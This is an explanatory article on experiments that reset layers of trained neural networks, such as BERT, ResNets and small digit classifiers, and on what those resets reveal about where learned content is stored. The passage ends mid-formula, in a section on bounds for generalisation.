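# What resetting the upper layers of a trained transformer shows about where its learned content is stored

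## What is a transformer layer, and what does it mean to reset one?

In a reset experiment, researchers overwrite some of a trained neural network's weights with random values or values from earlier in training, then measure what the network can still do or how quickly further training repairs it. They usually want to find out which parts of the network hold the results of training. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, suit this method because they are stacks of layers with the same shape, and a researcher can reset one layer and leave the rest alone. In several transformers, resetting the layers nearest the output has caused surprisingly little damage, or damage that further training quickly repairs.

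In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) reset part of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They took the 24-layer version and replaced the trained numbers with random ones in its top layers (between one and six, depending on the task) and in a small output unit above them. They then trained the whole network briefly on a language task. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the partly reset network averaged 72.6% accuracy over 20 runs, compared with 69.5% for an intact BERT given the same training. The partly reset network did better on average on all eight datasets they tried, though longer training narrowed the gap.

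Google had used a lot of computation to train those layers, yet resetting them did no harm. One natural reading is that they held little useful content and that what BERT had learned was stored in the lower layers. Whether that follows depends on what a layer does and what "learned" means.

### Weights, training and checkpoints

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, most of which are in large matrices that multiply the input. Before training, a program fills these matrices with small random values. BERT's came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02, and Zhang and colleagues drew their replacement weights from the same distribution. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and drew each initial weight uniformly from a range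 that narrows as the number of inputs grows. For a first layer with 784 inputs, one per pixel, the range is about −0.036 to 0.036. Such random values keep signals at a workable size but carry no information about digits or language.

Training then changes the weights in small steps. At each step, the network processes a batch of examples, a formula scores its errors, and calculus gives the direction to move each weight to reduce that score. An optimiser moves all the weights slightly in those directions. Because all the layers change together, each one adapts to the particular layers around it.

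Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from before the first step lets a researcher re-initialise a layer, which means returning it to its exact starting values. Re-randomising a layer means giving it a fresh random draw, and rewinding it means returning it to a later checkpoint. (Some papers use these terms differently. Zhang and colleagues write "re-initialize" for a fresh draw.) Developers often publish only the finished weights, which prevents outsiders from re-initialising or rewinding layers. Mason-Williams and colleagues could re-initialise Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, because its starting values are public, but they had to use fresh draws for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They call a layer robust if resetting it has no noticeable effect on performance, and critical if resetting it badly damages performance.

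Language models are trained in phases, starting with pretraining, a long phase on general text. BERT was pretrained to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. Most later models are pretrained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Models and their training data have also grown much larger. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open Chinese models, the family's larger model has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights and was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens.

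Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a particular task, and it is usually far shorter than pretraining. In the BERT experiments, some datasets had only 1,000 examples, and the standard three passes over them took 96 steps. Even ordinary fine-tuning of BERT starts with one random component, a new output layer that replaces the original one for the task. Training then updates all the weights together.

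Zhang and colleagues point out that pretrained weights both carry over information from pretraining and serve as the starting point for fine-tuning. A reset changes both. If the score goes up after a reset, the old weights may have held nothing useful for the task, or they may have held a lot of useful information but been a bad starting point.

### Inside a layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the base version, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Diagrams usually show the input entering at the bottom, so the lower layers are nearest the input and the upper or top layers are nearest the output. "Deeper" and "later" also mean nearer the output.

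Each layer, or block, has two main parts. One is attention, which moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes weights for other tokens and adds up information from them in those proportions, so the vector for "bank" in "the river bank" can include information from "river". In models that predict the next token, attention draws only on the current token and those before it.

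The feed-forward part works on each position separately. In the 2017 design it multiplies the 512 numbers by one matrix to get 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 512:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the matrices, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of learned offsets. The two matrices hold about 2.1 million weights, and the attention part of the same encoder layer holds roughly 1 million. If learned content were spread in proportion to the number of weights, about two thirds of it would be in the feed-forward part.

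Mason-Williams and colleagues use "layer" for a single matrix inside one of Pythia-1B's blocks rather than for the whole block, so their resets of that model are much smaller than the BERT resets.

Layers also contain normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Early transformers, such as BERT, normalise after each part of the layer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that modern ones normalise before each part.

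### The residual connection

The feature that matters most for resets is the residual connection, a path that carries a layer's input around the layer and adds the layer's output to it:

h′ = h + F(h)

In this formula, h is the vector that enters the layer, F(h) is what the layer computes from it, and h′ is the vector passed to the next layer. Each layer actually makes two such additions, one from attention and one from the feed-forward part, and F combines them. Because a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it, researchers often call the running total the "residual stream", as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains.

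Written out for a stack of three layers, with h₀ as the vector that enters the first, the total is

h₃ = h₀ + F₁(h₀) + F₂(h₁) + F₃(h₂)

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, give the formula for any number of layers and stress that the early signal reaches the late layers unchanged. The formula is exact only where normalisation comes before each part. BERT rescales the total after every addition, so the earlier material survives but at a different size.

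If a researcher resets layer 3, only the last term changes, and everything the lower layers contributed is still there. If the researcher resets layer 1 instead, its own term changes, and layers 2 and 3 also receive inputs unlike any they received in training. So even if training had put equal amounts of useful content into every layer, we would expect a reset near the top to do less damage, because it changes the inputs to fewer layers. Therefore, the fact that resetting a layer does little damage doesn't by itself show that the layer is nearly empty.

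Ferrando and colleagues show that the final step, which turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, can be split into a sum in the same way, with each attention part and each feed-forward part making its own direct contribution to the scores. Measuring these contributions is easier than finding where content is stored, because a lower layer may add little to the scores directly and still supply information that the upper layers use.

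Some of the newest models do more than add each layer's output to its input. DeepSeek-V4 keeps four parallel streams and mixes them between layers, with a constraint that prevents the mixing from amplifying the signal. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works with designs in which the model learns which earlier outputs to draw on, whereas a standard transformer adds them all with equal weight. Resetting a layer in such a network might have different effects, because the route around the layer is partly learned.

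### Why a reset differs from a deletion

Resetting a layer is different from deleting it. In the notation above, deleting a layer gives h′ = h, so the input passes unchanged to the next layer. Resetting it gives h′ = h + R(h), where R is a calculation of the same shape as F but with untrained weights. A reset layer therefore still adds something to the stream. The same input always produces the same addition, but training has not fitted that addition to the layers above.

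A reset without retraining therefore tests two things together: whether the network can work without F(h), and whether it can work with R(h) in its place. Deletion tests only the first. Lad, Lee and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). The models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-choice accuracy, and the middle layers were the most expendable, but removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. These results don't directly show what random weights in those positions would have done, because a layer the network can do without may still do harm when its output is arbitrary.

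Deleting layers and resetting them also differ when the network is retrained afterward. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) describes removing the top layers and attaching the task's output layer to the highest one left, which produces a shallower network with fewer weights to adjust. A reset network still has all of its layers, and fine-tuning can make the random ones useful. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) chose resets over deletion because resets keep the architecture and capacity constant and change only the starting values. They also note that the residual connection makes it easy for the network to learn to ignore a reset layer that does not help.

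A good score after resetting a layer and retraining the model therefore has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have made the layer's output harmless, or it may have trained the layer to do something new. Deleting the layer removes this ambiguity, although the remaining layers can still adapt.

### Four things "learned content" can mean

A transformer's weights hold at least four kinds of learned content, and there is no strong reason to expect them all to be stored in the same place.

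General features are patterns useful for many purposes. The standard example in image networks is the edge detector. In language models, an example might be joining word fragments into words or distinguishing nouns from verbs. *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019), a study of which layers need fine-tuning, reports that the evidence at the time favoured universal features in the early layers and task-specific processing in the later ones. This view is much of why the BERT result seemed to make sense.

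Task skills are what a network needs to do one job well, such as telling a favourable film review from a hostile one. Predicting hidden words, the pretraining objective, is also such a job. A layer could be very good at turning features into these predictions but useless for classifying sentiment. Replacing it would then not harm a sentiment classifier, however much the layer had learned.

Facts are particular associations, such as that between a country and its capital. Two models can have similar skills but differ greatly in how many facts they know. DeepSeek-V4's smaller pretrained model has 284 billion weights, and its larger one has 1.6 trillion. They score almost the same on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems (86.9 and 87.5), so an experimenter who measured only reasoning would hardly notice the difference between them. But on SimpleQA Verified, a benchmark of short factual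 questions, the smaller model scores 30.1 and the larger 55.2.

The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the feed-forward parts of the middle layers as the main carriers of factual recall. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) attached extra memory weights to a frozen model and found that they worked less well in the first ten layers than in deeper layers or spread evenly. This is evidence about where added memory is useful, and an ordinary model may store its facts elsewhere, but it fits poorly with the idea that everything of value is stored in the lowest layers.

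Memorised examples are training items that the network has fitted individually, such as a mislabelled picture for which it gives the same wrong label it saw in training, or a paragraph it can reproduce word for word. Each is tied to one item, whereas a fact usually appears in training in many wordings and can be asked for in many more. The network may reproduce a memorised paragraph only when the prompt repeats its opening.

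A reset might remove one of these and spare the others, and which losses are detected depends on the test. Accuracy on film reviews is very weak evidence of whether the model can still name capitals. An average score over ordinary text could barely change even if thousands of rare facts were lost, because rare facts account for so few of the words.

A piece of learned content also may not have a single location. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) cites two results on this question. Niu and colleagues (2024) found that edits to a factual association often fail to carry over to the reversed relation or to synonymous wordings, so being able to change one prediction is weaker evidence about storage than it appears. Chen and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights unchanged and found several mechanisms, with little overlap, that each supported the same task. If a network can do a task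 in more than one way, removing one working mechanism may not lower the score, so a harmless reset doesn't necessarily show that the layer stored little.

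## How is a reset experiment carried out?

Researchers use the word "reset" for procedures that test different things, and a layer can look expendable under one of them and essential under another. Most of the experiments share a sequence of steps:

1. Train a network and save its weights at intervals, including once before training starts, or download a network that someone else has trained.
2. Score the intact network on a fixed set of test examples.
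3. Pick one or more layers and overwrite their weights, leaving all the other weights as they are.
4. Test the altered network at once, or train it further first. If it gets further training, give an intact copy the same amount.
5. Compare the altered network's score with the intact network's.
6. Put the trained weights back and repeat with the next layer, and with other random seeds.

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) ran reset experiments on image classifiers in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (This is a different Zhang from the one in the BERT experiments.) They trained each network for 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass over the training data, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They then reset each layer to its weights from a series of these checkpoints and plotted the resulting errors as a grid of layers against epochs. They set no general cut-off for a negligible loss, because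 the loss was either clearly negligible or clearly not for each layer they tested.

### What replaces the trained weights

Write θᵢ for all the weights in layer i of a network with n layers, θᵢ⁰ for their values before training, and θᵢᶠ for their final values. Re-initialising layer i produces the network

(θ₁ᶠ, …, θᵢ₋₁ᶠ, θᵢ⁰, θᵢ₊₁ᶠ, …, θₙᶠ)

Rewinding puts θᵢᵗ, the layer's weights after t epochs, in the same slot, and re-randomising puts in a fresh draw.

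Re-randomising a layer with a fresh draw is a harsher test than re-initialising it to θᵢ⁰. Both sets of values are random, but the other layers adapted during training to a layer that started from θᵢ⁰. In a small digit classifier, Zhang, Bengio and Singer could re-initialise any one layer above the first with little loss of accuracy, but re-randomising any one layer reduced the network to guessing.

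Rewinding can show when a layer underwent the changes that the network's performance depends on. If returning a layer to epoch 5 does no harm but returning it to the start does, those changes happened within the first five epochs. Later checkpoints aren't always safer, though. In some versions of an image network called ResNet-50, for many layers, returning the layer to the end of the first epoch hurt performance more than returning it to the start. Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that training makes large changes early on and rebalances the layers afterward.

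For a fresh draw, the experimenter also has to choose the distribution. Tamkin and colleagues copied BERT's original initialisation, including cutting off the normal distribution at −0.04 and 0.04 and setting every normalisation scale to 1 and every offset to 0. Trained weights may have a different spread, so a reset can change their typical size as well as erase their pattern. *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (2021) separates the two effects by comparing a pretrained GPT-2 with a random network whose weights match the pretrained ones in mean and standard deviation, layer by layer. If the pretrained network still does better, the advantage comes from how the weights are arranged rather than their overall size.

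The replacement can also be a mixture of the initial and trained weights. For example, averaging θᵢ⁰ and θᵢᶠ undoes half of the change that training made to each weight. Module criticality, described below, uses such mixtures.

### How many layers at once

Resetting one layer tests whether the network still performs well without that layer's training when the other layers keep theirs. If two layers hold the same content, resetting either one alone may have little effect, so the test can miss that content. Resetting several layers together is a stricter test. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that layers that were robust to being reset one at a time were generally not robust to being reset together, although in some networks they could reset about half the layers without much loss in performance by choosing alternate ones.

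Fine-tuning experiments usually reset every layer above some layer k. Tamkin and colleagues did this with the 12-layer version of BERT for every k from 0 to 12. At k = 12 the model is intact, and at k = 0 only its word embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) are kept. Lowering k changes both how many layers are reset and how far down the resets reach. To separate these effects, they also reset each run of three neighbouring layers in turn, to test whether those three are necessary for a given score. In a separate test, they kept those three and reset the other nine, to see whether the three are enough to beat a fully random stack.

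Some experiments reset more than layers. In the BERT experiments, Zhang and colleagues also reset a small output unit, and they found that resetting that unit alone brought some improvement. Without that separate run, they would have credited the whole gain to the layers.

Papers also differ in how much of the network they reset at once. Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset whole residual blocks in ResNets, each with several matrices. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports resets of only the feed-forward part of one layer, in GPT-2 and in a transformer that classifies images. A finding that "one layer" is robust may therefore refer to a whole block, to the feed-forward part that holds about two thirds of a block's weights, or to a single matrix.

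### Whether training follows the reset

If the experimenter tests the network immediately after the reset, with no further training, the score measures how well the remaining trained layers work with the replacement weights.

A second option is to train only the reset layer and hold the others fixed. Any recovery must then come from that layer relearning, because the other layers can't change to compensate. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, ran a similar experiment on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model with 30 layers numbered 0 to 29. He damaged one layer at a time and trained that layer alone for up to 200 steps. The damage was milder than a reset. He added random noise with half the standard deviation of the layer's own weights, so much of the trained pattern remained.

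He measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6. Noise in layer 23 raised it to only 26.5, and 150 steps of retraining brought it within 10% of the original. Noise in layer 11 raised it to 4,323, and after 200 steps it was still 176. Noise in the top layer raised it to 1,289, and retraining lowered it only to 41.5. He used only ten test sentences, and noise in layer 17 improved perplexity before any retraining, so we should trust only the largest differences.

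Most of the BERT experiments train the whole network after the reset. This gives the best chance of recovery, but it also makes the result depend on the details of training, several of which Tamkin and colleagues checked. With 5,000 training examples, going beyond three epochs made little difference, but with 500, five epochs gave scores several percentage points higher than three. Stopping at three would have made some unfinished training look like lost content. They also tried a learning rate five times higher for the reset layers, to help them catch up, but the scores were more variable and no better on average. With few examples, the results also depended on which ones were chosen, so they ran 50 trials with different samples at the 500-example size.

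If a reset network is trained further, it should be compared with an intact copy that gets the same extra training. In *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, Wang and Tu (2020) trained translation models and then re-initialised the seven least important of each model's 30 attention and feed-forward parts. They trained the whole model for another 20,000 steps and did the same with an intact copy. On English to German, the reset model reached 27.70 BLEU (a score for overlap with human translations) and the intact copy 27.53. On English to French, the scores were 41.03 and 40.63. Because both models had the extra steps, those steps can't explain the reset model's higher scores, but both differences are below the 0.5 points that Wang and Tu treat as significant elsewhere in the paper.

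### What gets measured

Accuracy counts right answers. Loss also reflects how much probability the model gave to them, so it can register damage that accuracy misses. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* gives both for a model that classifies film reviews, before and after a reset of one feed-forward part:

| | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.50% | 0.372 |
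| After the reset | 68.75% | 0.645 |
| After the reset and fine-tuning | 87.50% | 0.428 |

Accuracy recovered fully, but the loss stayed about 15% above its original value. The pattern was similar on two other classification datasets, where accuracy and loss both ended slightly above their original values. On two language-modelling datasets, the loss ended below the original. The extra training could explain this, because the comparison is with the original model and not with an intact copy that had the same fine-tuning.

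Speed of recovery is a third measure. Wietrzykowski counted steps until perplexity fell below a threshold. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, used the average training accuracy over 100 epochs of fine-tuning, which is higher when a network learns early. When they fine-tuned an image network from different pretraining checkpoints, the gain in speed levelled off around checkpoint 10, but final accuracy on two of the datasets kept rising until about checkpoint 60. A reset network that recovers quickly therefore won't necessarily recover fully.

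### Module criticality

A plain re-initialisation tests a layer only at its initial weights, θᵢ⁰. It therefore puts two layers in the same critical group if fully resetting either ruins the network, even if one would still have worked with nine tenths of its training undone and the other fails after losing a tenth.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, proposed a measure that separates such cases. Their "module" is a single linear step in the network, such as one matrix. For module i, they take the straight line between its starting and final weights:

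θᵢᵅ = (1 − α)θᵢ⁰ + αθᵢᶠ, with α between 0 and 1

At α = 1 the module has its trained weights, and at α = 0 it is fully re-initialised. The researchers lower α from 1 while every other module keeps its trained weights. In the image network whose results they plot, the error rose steadily as α fell. The lowest α at which the network still works shows how much of that module's training the network needs.

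That number alone doesn't show how precise the weights have to be. At some point on the line, the network may fail if the weights shift even a little, so Chatterji and colleagues also add random noise to them. They compare the line to the floor of a valley that runs from the trained weights to the starting ones. The valley stays wide and low all the way if a module isn't critical, but for a critical module it narrows or its floor rises before it reaches the starting weights.

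The full definition combines the position on the line with the width of the valley:

μᵢ = the minimum, over α and σ between 0 and 1, of α² ‖θᵢᶠ − θᵢ⁰‖² / σ²

subject to: average of L(θᵢᵅ + u) ≤ ε, where u is drawn from N(0, σ²)

- μᵢ is the criticality of module i.
- ‖θᵢᶠ − θᵢ⁰‖ is the distance that training moved the module's weights: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- u is the noise, an independent random number added to each weight, and σ is its standard deviation.
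- L is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong with module i altered and the rest intact. The average is over many draws of the noise.
- ε is the highest error the experimenter will accept. Chatterji and colleagues used 0.1 when they compared networks.

A small α lowers the score, since the network then needs little of the module's training. A large σ also lowers it, since the weights can then be imprecise. The final score is the lowest one given by any combination of α and σ that keeps the error within ε.

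Suppose training moved two modules by the same distance, 10, and both fail the plain test. Module A meets the error limit at α = 0.2 with noise of σ = 0.1, so its criticality is 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. For module B, the best combination that meets the limit is α = 0.8 with σ = 0.02, which gives 0.64 × 100 / 0.0004 = 160,000. B's criticality is 400 times A's, a difference the plain test doesn't show. Any module that stays within the limit at α = 0 with a little noise added has a criticality of zero, so the measure doesn't rank these robust modules against each other, only those that fail the plain test.

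Wang and Tu applied a simpler version to translation transformers. They left out the noise and the distance, and measured criticality as the smallest α that kept the loss of translation quality under 0.5 BLEU points. In the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, setting the output of one of the lowest feed-forward parts to zero did a lot of damage, and so did returning its weights to their initial values or close to them. But restoring a modest fraction of the change from training was enough to bring performance back, so these parts had low criticality.

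Neyshabur and colleagues also extended the definition by following the route the weights took through the saved checkpoints, as well as the straight line, and by scaling the noise to the size of each module's weights. In their fine-tuned image networks, the valleys became narrower toward the output, which means the upper modules were more critical, so the top isn't the easiest part to reset in every neural network.

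Inspecting the weights has not been enough to identify critical modules. Chatterji and colleagues compared the spectrum of each weight matrix, the set of numbers that describe how strongly it stretches its input in different directions, and found similar spectra in a critical and a non-critical module. The distance from the starting weights didn't distinguish the modules either, and Zhang, Bengio and Singer had already found the same with two other measures of distance. The network can depend more on a small change to one layer than on a large change to another. The formula for criticality includes this distance, but the distance is informative only when combined with α and σ, which are found by running the network.

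Chatterji and colleagues designed the measure to predict how well networks generalise, meaning how small the gap is between their errors on new data and on training data. They added up the criticality of all the modules in each of nine image networks and ranked the networks by the total. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.55 on each of two datasets (1 would be perfect agreement), higher than six older measures achieved. But for four versions of one network that differed only in width, the ranking on one dataset was the exact reverse of the true order. Criticality evidently reflects something about how a network relies on its training, but it is an imperfect guide even to generalisation.

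### How much does a random layer disturb the signal?

When nobody retrains the network, the damage depends partly on how large the random layer's output is beside the signal that the residual connection carries. Suppose the signal is a vector of length 100 and the reset layer adds a random vector of length 5 at right angles to it. (In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is nearly always close to perpendicular to any given one.) Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular. Between the signal before and after the addition, it is

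100 / √(100² + 5²) ≈ 0.999

If the random output has length 50, the similarity falls to about 0.89. If ten reset layers each add a vector of length 5, all perpendicular to one another, the similarity is 100 / √(100² + 10 × 5²) ≈ 0.988. Because the ten vectors are perpendicular, their sum has length about 16, not 50. Many small random outputs can therefore do less harm than one large one.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* suggests that the damage in its own tests was mild because the residual connection carries the signal past the reset part and standard starting weights are small. But small weights don't guarantee a small output, because each output number sums over many of them. For example, each feed-forward part in the 12-layer BERT has 768 inputs and 3,072 inner units. An input with entries of typical size 1 has a length of about 28. If the weights are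 drawn at random with a standard deviation of 0.02, the feed-forward formula given earlier yields an output with a length of about 12, more than two fifths of the input's.

The effect of this random output depends on where the network normalises. In most modern transformers, each part receives a normalised copy of the signal, so the random output has a length of about 12 however long the signal is. If the signal has grown to a length of 100 by the upper layers, the output changes its direction only slightly. In lower layers, where the signal is shorter, the same output changes its direction more.

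A reset also removes the layer's trained output, which the example so far leaves out. Suppose the trained layer added a useful vector of length 30, also perpendicular to the signal. Removing it without a replacement leaves a similarity of 0.958 to the original total. Adding the random vector of length 5 lowers this only to 0.957, so nearly all the change comes from losing the trained output. Even a similarity of 0.999 doesn't guarantee that later layers will work as before, because one of them may depend on a direction that accounts for very little of the signal's length.

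BERT normalises after each addition. This returns the signal to a standard size, so it can't grow large enough to make later random outputs small by comparison. Each new output is also added to a signal that has already lost part of its original content. If ten random outputs of length 50 are added to a signal of length 100 without rescaling, the similarity to the original signal is about 0.53. If the network rescales the total to length 100 after each addition, the similarity is about 0.33.

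The normalisation also lies on the main path, so the residual connection doesn't bypass it. Tamkin and colleagues point out that resetting a BERT layer therefore cancels the effect of the last normalisation in the layer below, even if the network learns to ignore the reset layer's output. They tested whether this mattered by resetting layers but keeping their trained normalisation scales and offsets. After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, these networks did no better than fully reset ones, and possibly worse, so losing those values probably isn't why a reset BERT performs worse.

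## What happens when layers are reset and the network is not retrained?

Zhang, Bengio and Singer first ran the test on the digit classifier from the last section. It has three hidden layers of 256 units and an output layer, and was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has no residual connections, so whatever the output layer uses has to pass through every layer below it. Only the first layer was critical under re-initialisation, but every layer was critical under re-randomisation.

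Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 networks, each with five hidden layers of 512 units. The intact networks classified 96.8% of the test images correctly on average. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the networks lost when one layer was reset.

| Layer | Loss after re-initialisation | Loss after re-randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nearest the input) | 39.9 | 86.9 |
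| 2 | 6.3 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 87.4 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 87.0 |
| 6 (output) | 7.0 | 86.8 |

With its first layer reset, the average network still classified about 57% of digits correctly. Resetting the middle layers reduced accuracy least, and resetting the output layer reduced it slightly more than resetting layer 2. Mason-Williams and colleagues class every layer above the first as robust, but a seven-point drop in accuracy roughly triples the error rate, from about 3% to about 10%. Resetting layers 3, 4 or 5 also raised the loss by 0.30 to 0.36, so the probability the network typically gave to the correct digit fell by a quarter or more, although it still mostly chose that digit.

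Resetting layer 4 to its starting weights lowered performance by 1.4 points, while setting it to new random weights lowered performance by 87.4. The other layers have adapted to layer 4's particular starting values, so new random ones don't work, but the network needs very little of what training changed in that layer.

Training may have left the upper layers almost where they started, in which case re-initialising them would change them very little and probably do little harm. Zhang, Bengio and Singer considered a version of this explanation in which error signals grow as they pass backward through the network, so the lower layers get larger updates. They doubted it because it would produce a gradual change from layer to layer, and they saw a sharp break after the first. The distance each layer had moved didn't match its robustness either. The match was better in VGG16, a larger image network,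 where the robust upper layers had moved less on average, although some individual weights in them had moved a long way.

### Deep image networks

VGG networks are stacks of convolutional layers, which scan an image for small patterns, and they have no residual connections. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, more of their layers were sensitive than in the digit network. The order was similar, with critical layers at the bottom and robust ones at the top.

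In ResNets, which do have residual connections, critical layers instead turned up throughout the network. A ResNet is divided into stages, and each new stage halves the width and height of the image and doubles the number of channels, the separate feature maps that describe it. Most blocks have a residual path that carries the input past unchanged, but the first block in a stage can't, because its input and output have different shapes. Each stage behaved rather like a small VGG, so a layer's height in the whole network was a poor guide to whether the network could work without that layer's training.

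Residual blocks that could be re-initialised without much harm to the network's performance could also be re-randomised, which was not true of any layer in the digit network. The final output layer, which has no path around it, could only be re-initialised without such harm. Zhang, Bengio and Singer suggest that in the robust blocks the signal on the residual path dominates whatever the block adds. If so, the layers above don't depend much on which random numbers the block contains.

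The table below gives their test error rates in percent. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The "one block reset" column gives the average and standard deviation over all the blocks except the first in each stage. For the last two columns, the researchers trained new networks in which all of those blocks either kept their random starting weights throughout training ("frozen") or were absent ("removed").

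| Dataset and network | Intact | One block reset | Frozen | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

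In ResNet-152 on ImageNet, re-initialising one block raised the error by only 0.68 points on average. The standard deviation is more than twice that, so most blocks must have had almost no effect when re-initialised, while a few must have raised the error by several points. The average excludes the first block of each of the four stages, where no path carries the input around the block unchanged.

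These networks performed poorly for their size. Zhang, Bengio and Singer had trained them without batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over a batch of examples, and without weight decay, which keeps weights small, because both change weights or signals for reasons unrelated to the task. With both, ResNet-152 reached an error of 22.6% on ImageNet. The networks trained with both methods still divided clearly into robust and critical layers.

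The "removed" figures are identical within each dataset because removing those blocks leaves all three networks with the same four. On CIFAR-10 this four-block network had an error of 9.23%, less than a percentage point worse than any of the full networks. The task hardly needed the removed blocks, which helps explain why the full networks could do without the training of almost any single block. On ImageNet, though, the four-block network was almost ten percentage points worse than the full ResNet-152.

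The frozen blocks test whether random layers are useful when the rest of the network can adapt to them from the start of training. They helped in ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where the error was 35.75% with them and 41.50% without them. Zhang, Bengio and Singer conclude that the network needs the random transformations to stay accurate on this harder task. That fits the results for the two deeper networks, but in ResNet-50, frozen blocks were worse than no blocks on both datasets.

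### Width and difficulty

To find out when layers become robust, Zhang, Bengio and Singer trained fully connected networks of several widths, five times each, and re-initialised each layer above the first, one at a time. On MNIST, the average damage shrank as the networks got wider. The trend was the same but weaker on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of classes and a similar number of training images, but whose photographs are harder to classify.

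In their account, a narrow network relies on every layer, while the bottom layer of a wide one can do enough that the rest need only act as random projections. Multiplying by a large random matrix roughly preserves which inputs are close together and which are far apart. If the first layer has separated the ones from the sevens, they will probably still be separate a few random layers later, and the trained output layer can tell them apart. With only a few units per layer, random mixing loses more of these distinctions, so the network needs trained weights to keep them.

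Task difficulty had the same effect in ResNets. In smaller ones such as ResNet-18, many blocks that were robust on CIFAR-10 became sensitive on ImageNet. A layer's robustness therefore depends on how much capacity the network has to spare for its task. The same layer of the same architecture can be robust in one training run and critical in another. Large language models have far more capacity than these image networks, which should make more layers robust, but their task is also far harder, which should make fewer robust. We therefore can't predict from the image results how many robust layers a language model will have.

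### Resetting several layers together

Zhang, Bengio and Singer tested an MNIST network with five hidden layers, in which each layer above the first was robust to re-initialisation on its own. When they re-initialised all five of those upper layers together, including the output layer, the network failed. Resetting two of every three layers was slightly less damaging, and resetting every other layer did little harm.

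This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the first layer held everything the network had learned. If it had, the five layers above would have been as dispensable together as they were separately. The network evidently needed some of their training, but not all of it at once. (What redundancy of this kind implies about storage is a question for later.)

ResNets on CIFAR-10 gave similar results. The researchers reset every block except the first in each stage. ResNet-18, which has only four such blocks, still performed fairly well, but the deeper networks did not. In ResNet-50, limiting the resets to the first and last stages helped a little, and resetting every other block helped more. With a well-chosen grouping, ResNet-152 also tolerated a reset of about half its layers. A trained layer after each random one may keep the signal close enough to the next layer's usual input, whereas errors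 build up across an unbroken run of random layers. Nobody knows whether alternation is the best pattern, because the 46 such blocks in ResNet-152 allow about 70 trillion possible groupings.

Another experiment in the same paper shows how the damage grows with the number of resets. Zhang, Bengio and Singer wanted to make a classifier harder to fool with doctored images, so they had it swap random weights into some of its blocks each time it ran. One network had four stages of four blocks. Its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell from 90.08% to 89.64% with one random block, 89.13% with two in different stages, and 88.24% with four, one in each stage. The loss was nearly half a point per block, and accuracy did not suddenly collapse even with a quarter of the blocks random. A network with two stages lost more, falling from 91.05% to 87.70% with two of its eight blocks random. Small losses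 from single resets can therefore add up, and an experimenter who tests each layer alone may dismiss each one as negligible.

Joint resets also matter for the theoretical use that Zhang, Bengio and Singer had in mind. Some results in learning theory limit how badly a network can do on new data according to how many weights it has. If a network has m weights and n training examples, and resetting a fraction ρ of the weights raises the training error by at most ε, then for the reset network

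error on new data ≤ training error of the original + ε + B((1 − ρ)m, n)

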